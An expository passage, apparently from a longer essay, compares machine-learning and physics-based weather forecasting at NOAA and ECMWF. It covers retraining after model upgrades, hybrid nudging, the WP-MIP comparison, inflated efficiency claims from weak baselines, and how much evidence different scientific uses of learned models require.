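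The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three weather models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). AIGFS, a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, makes single forecasts. AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts, and HGEFS combines those with 31 physics-based ones. In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), NOAA's developers report that a 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. HGEFS outperformed both of its component ensembles on all major atmospheric fields. It also improved hurricane track forecasts, but it predicted hurricane strength less accurately than the physics-based ensemble alone.

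Pooling could easily have that effect. If 20 of the 31 physics-based forecasts contain a Category 4 hurricane and none of the 31 learned ones do, the physics-based ensemble gives a 65% chance and the pooled one gives 32%. A forecaster can see the disagreement only by looking at the two halves separately.

These centres already run a physics-based model, so adding a learned one increases their energy use very little. ECMWF's figures put the increase at about 0.1% for ensemble forecasts. The centres would get the widely reported savings only if they switched off the physics-based model.

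### Plans for the physics-based models

Neither centre is preparing to do that soon. ECMWF upgraded both of its systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). In April, the US National Weather Service proposed upgrading its physics-based Global Forecast System from version 16 to version 17 (Yang, 2026, *Public Information Statement 26-29*). Kirstine Dale of the UK's Met Office told AI Magazine (2026) that machine learning won't replace physics-based models in the foreseeable future and she expects a blend of the two.

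In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) gave three reasons for keeping its physics-based system. Every operational forecast, learned or not, depends on that system's data assimilation. No other system can supply the full range of products at the resolution users need. And standalone learned systems are "not yet operationally proven". The next major scientific upgrade of the IFS will come after ECMWF installs its next supercomputer.

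The same slides describe a second line of research, toward a fully learned system that forecasts directly from observations. One purpose of this research is to protect ECMWF against changes in the supercomputer market. ECMWF has a prototype but gives no date for replacing anything with it.

Erich Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich who worked on the study of record-breaking weather, called its results a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models "too quickly". He told Tandon (2026), who covered the study in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that people most need accurate forecasts before weather that may break a record, because those forecasts trigger early warnings. In the decision rule, L is largest on the cases where the learned models did worst.

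His advice still looks sound, but part of the evidence for it has weakened. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study, told Tandon that the models it tested were an older generation, and newer learned ensembles have since done better on record heat. The case for keeping physics-based models now rests more on how learned models handle storm strength, the products they lack, and their need for starting states from physics-based models.

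### An upgrade that made learned forecasts worse

ECMWF's upgrade of the IFS in May 2026 showed that that dependence can cause problems. The new version changed how the model treats the ocean and sea ice, and it produced more accurate starting states. Before the switch, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, tested learned models on two months of the new states. The IFS's own forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS got worse.

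The three that got worse had all gone through *fine-tuning*, a last round of training on ECMWF's recent operational data. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues say this step is key to the best possible forecasts, but it also ties a model more closely to the exact character of its starting states. So the models that had gained most from ECMWF's data were the most exposed when an improvement in that data caused a distribution shift without any unusual weather.

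ECMWF had run the old and new systems in parallel, so its scientists found the problem before it reached users. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the repair in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. They had five months of prototype data from the new system. Finishing the training on those data alone worked poorly, because the model either learned too little from them or fitted them too closely. Mixing them with the older data worked better.

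The repaired model beat its predecessor when both started from the new states. Its errors for Arctic air temperature near the surface were still up to 30% larger than before the upgrade when measured against ECMWF's own analyses, though the increase was less evident against observations. Running both systems therefore takes more than computing, because each major upgrade of one can force retraining and testing of the other. ECMWF stopped running the four outside models.

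### Blending the two

Some centres now combine the systems inside a single forecast. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF researchers let the physics-based model run as usual but pull its large-scale patterns towards a learned forecast. For those patterns, the model's state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = physics(x) + (x_learned − x) / τ

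where τ sets the strength of the pull. ECMWF's version uses 12 hours and acts only on patterns wider than about 2,000 km. If nothing else were happening, a difference between the two forecasts would shrink to 37% of its size in 12 hours. Smaller features, such as the winds near a storm's centre, develop according to the physics.

A hybrid is a good way to get the gains of both systems, but it loses some of the physics-based model's check on the learned one, because it follows the learned forecast at large scales whether or not that forecast is right. Canada's hybrid, for example, picked up the gradual cooling error of the learned model that guides it. To keep the full check, a centre still has to run the physics-based model separately and compare the forecasts.

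### A common test for all three kinds of model

The example comes from WP-MIP, a World Meteorological Organization project that McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name. Eleven institutions have contributed physics-based, learned or hybrid forecasts. Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, started three days apart through 2024. The organizers chose that year because most of the learned models had not trained on it. Centres can submit one set of forecasts from their own starting states and another from ECMWF's, so researchers can separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting state.

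In early results, most of the learned models predicted temperature about 5 km up with errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, but all the learned models had too little wind energy in patterns smaller than about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model had the smallest temperature errors after day seven. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that it did this by smoothing away whatever it couldn't predict. The hybrids kept much more of the fine structure, but their errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the learned models that guided them.

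They therefore treat a good score on standard measures as necessary but not sufficient, and plan to test properties that forecasters usually take for granted in physics-based models. One test will check whether forecasts are physically possible, since some learned models have predicted negative rainfall. In another, working meteorologists will rate rainfall forecasts without knowing which model made them. The project will provide less evidence about rare events because it covers one year and contains no ensembles.

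### Are the gains real?

If g is an overestimate, even a small risk may not be worth taking. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed machine learning beat a standard numerical method at solving the equations of fluid flow. Sixty of them, or 79%, had compared the learned solver with a weak baseline.

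A fair comparison, on their account, has to use an efficient conventional method and compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a conventional solver computes a two-dimensional flow on a fine grid, and a learned solver gives a rougher answer in a hundredth of the time. A conventional solver on a grid eight times coarser in each direction has 64 times fewer cells and can usually take time steps eight times longer, so it needs about 512 times less computation. If its answer is as good as the learned solver's, it is about five times faster than the learned solver, despite the latter's advertised hundredfold speedup.

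McGreivy later wrote, in the essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), that the advantage of learned solvers usually disappeared when he compared them with the best numerical methods. The review also found signs that researchers underreport negative results. Its 79% figure for weak baselines covers only articles that claimed success in one field, and a solver tested against a weak baseline might still have beaten a strong one. Conventional methods for fluid equations are also hard to beat because mathematicians have improved them for decades, whereas the alternative to Zoobot was waiting years for volunteers to classify galaxies.

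The weather results are more reliable, because the centres compare learned models with their own best operational systems. The efficiency figures still need care, because they compare models at different resolutions. A physics-based model on AIFS's 31 km grid would need roughly 40 times less computation than one at 9 km, which would reduce ECMWF's reported efficiency gain from a factor of 1,000 to about 25. But the coarser physics-based model would forecast worse, and AIFS already beats the 9 km model on many measures. The factor of 1,000 is therefore fair for users who need only those measures, but not relevant to those who need detail at 9 km, which AIFS doesn't provide.

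NOAA's numbers show a similar gap. AIGFS uses 0.3% of the computing of a physics-based model with a finer grid, a saving of more than 300-fold. Wang and colleagues put the learned ensemble at 9% of the computing of a physics-based ensemble with the same grid spacing, an 11-fold saving. The grid may be only part of the reason for the difference. TechSpot reports that NOAA's savings leave out the energy used in training.

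Accuracy gains can also be partly an artefact, as with the Chinese model's smoothing. For the second version of AIFS, Chantry and colleagues at ECMWF deliberately accepted slightly worse standard scores for the single forecast in return for less smoothing, because they thought a less smoothed forecast would be more useful.

### How practitioners become confident

Most learned components are developed without the backing of a forecasting centre, and the people who build them decide when a result is good enough. For *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon (2023) interviewed data scientists at a US national laboratory and analysed the answers of ten who worked with neural networks. These ten had an average of 3.7 years of experience.

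The scientists relied mainly on test metrics, rules of thumb from experience, and whether their results looked similar to published ones. They chose a network's settings largely by trial and error, and one said there was no way to know whether the model and settings were correct. Several had found mistakes in how the data had been prepared, sometimes only much later, when the errors showed up in the model's results. One tested a model on a variety of datasets to learn where it would fail, and another wanted a colleague who knew neural networks to look at the output. Some felt more confident if the model seemed to be right for the right reasons.

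Ten people at one laboratory can't represent a profession, and the interviews predate the current generation of tools. But McGreivy and Hakim's review makes the reliance on published results worrying, because a researcher who checks a new solver against a literature full of weak baselines will be reassured by inflated numbers. The themes that Baweja and colleagues report are also almost entirely about accuracy. They don't describe anyone asking for more evidence because a mistake would have serious consequences, although none of the interview questions they list covered that.

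### Where there is no conventional alternative

The decision rule compares a learned component with a conventional process, but sometimes no conventional process can do the job. Hogg and Villar say that machine learning is then effectively required. They say this happens mostly in the operations of large projects, where data arrive too fast or in too large a volume for other methods.

Their astronomical example is the Rubin Observatory's sky survey, which they expected to produce some 100,000 events of possible interest every night. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 11 days of nonstop work to get through one night's list. If the alternative is leaving most of the list unread, a learned classifier can miss many events and still be worth using.

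Hogg and Villar are much stricter about emulators whose output goes straight into a measurement, and about catalogues of learned labels that other scientists average over. In those uses, they write, machine learning "simply cannot be used" without causing substantial scientific mistakes. Yet they also say that emulators allow projects that would otherwise be impossible. Without an emulator, such a project would produce no result, so a flat ban is hard to defend. Scientists could publish the result with an honest estimate of the emulator's error, or label it provisional until somebody reruns a sample with the full simulation.

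### From lens candidates to triggers

The amount of evidence a scientist should demand depends mainly on whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do, and whether an independent check exists. The table lists uses roughly in order of how much evidence they need, from least to most.

| Use | Can scientists go back? | Cost of an unnoticed error | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
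| Proposing lenses or drug molecules | Yes | Usually a missed candidate | Follow-up of each proposal |
| Labelling galaxies | Yes, the images remain | Biased averages | Volunteers judge a random sample |
| Emulating a simulation | Yes, at the full computing cost | A hidden discovery or a wrong projection | A few full reruns, but no observations of a future climate |
| Reconstructing fast medical scans | Only by scanning again | A missed or invented lesion | Other images from the same examination |
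| Forecasting dangerous weather | No, once the storm arrives | Lives and property | A physics-based forecast beforehand, and the outcome within days |
| Sole control of a collider trigger | Never | Possibly a lost discovery | Random samples, too small for rare events |

The middle of this order is debatable. A wrong storm warning can kill people, which is rarely true of a wrong emulator. But forecasters get hundreds of chances a year to discover that their model is failing, and a cosmologist may get none. Good ways of catching errors can therefore justify using a learned model where errors are dangerous, and poor ones should count against using it even where errors do little immediate harm.

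A component's place also depends on how scientists connect it to the rest of the pipeline. A learned trigger that could veto other triggers would belong in the last row. The learned triggers at CMS can only add events, so physicists could start using them with far less evidence. Weather centres have similarly kept their physics-based models running alongside learned ones. A centre that switched off its physics-based model to save computing would need much stronger evidence about the same learned model than it needs today.
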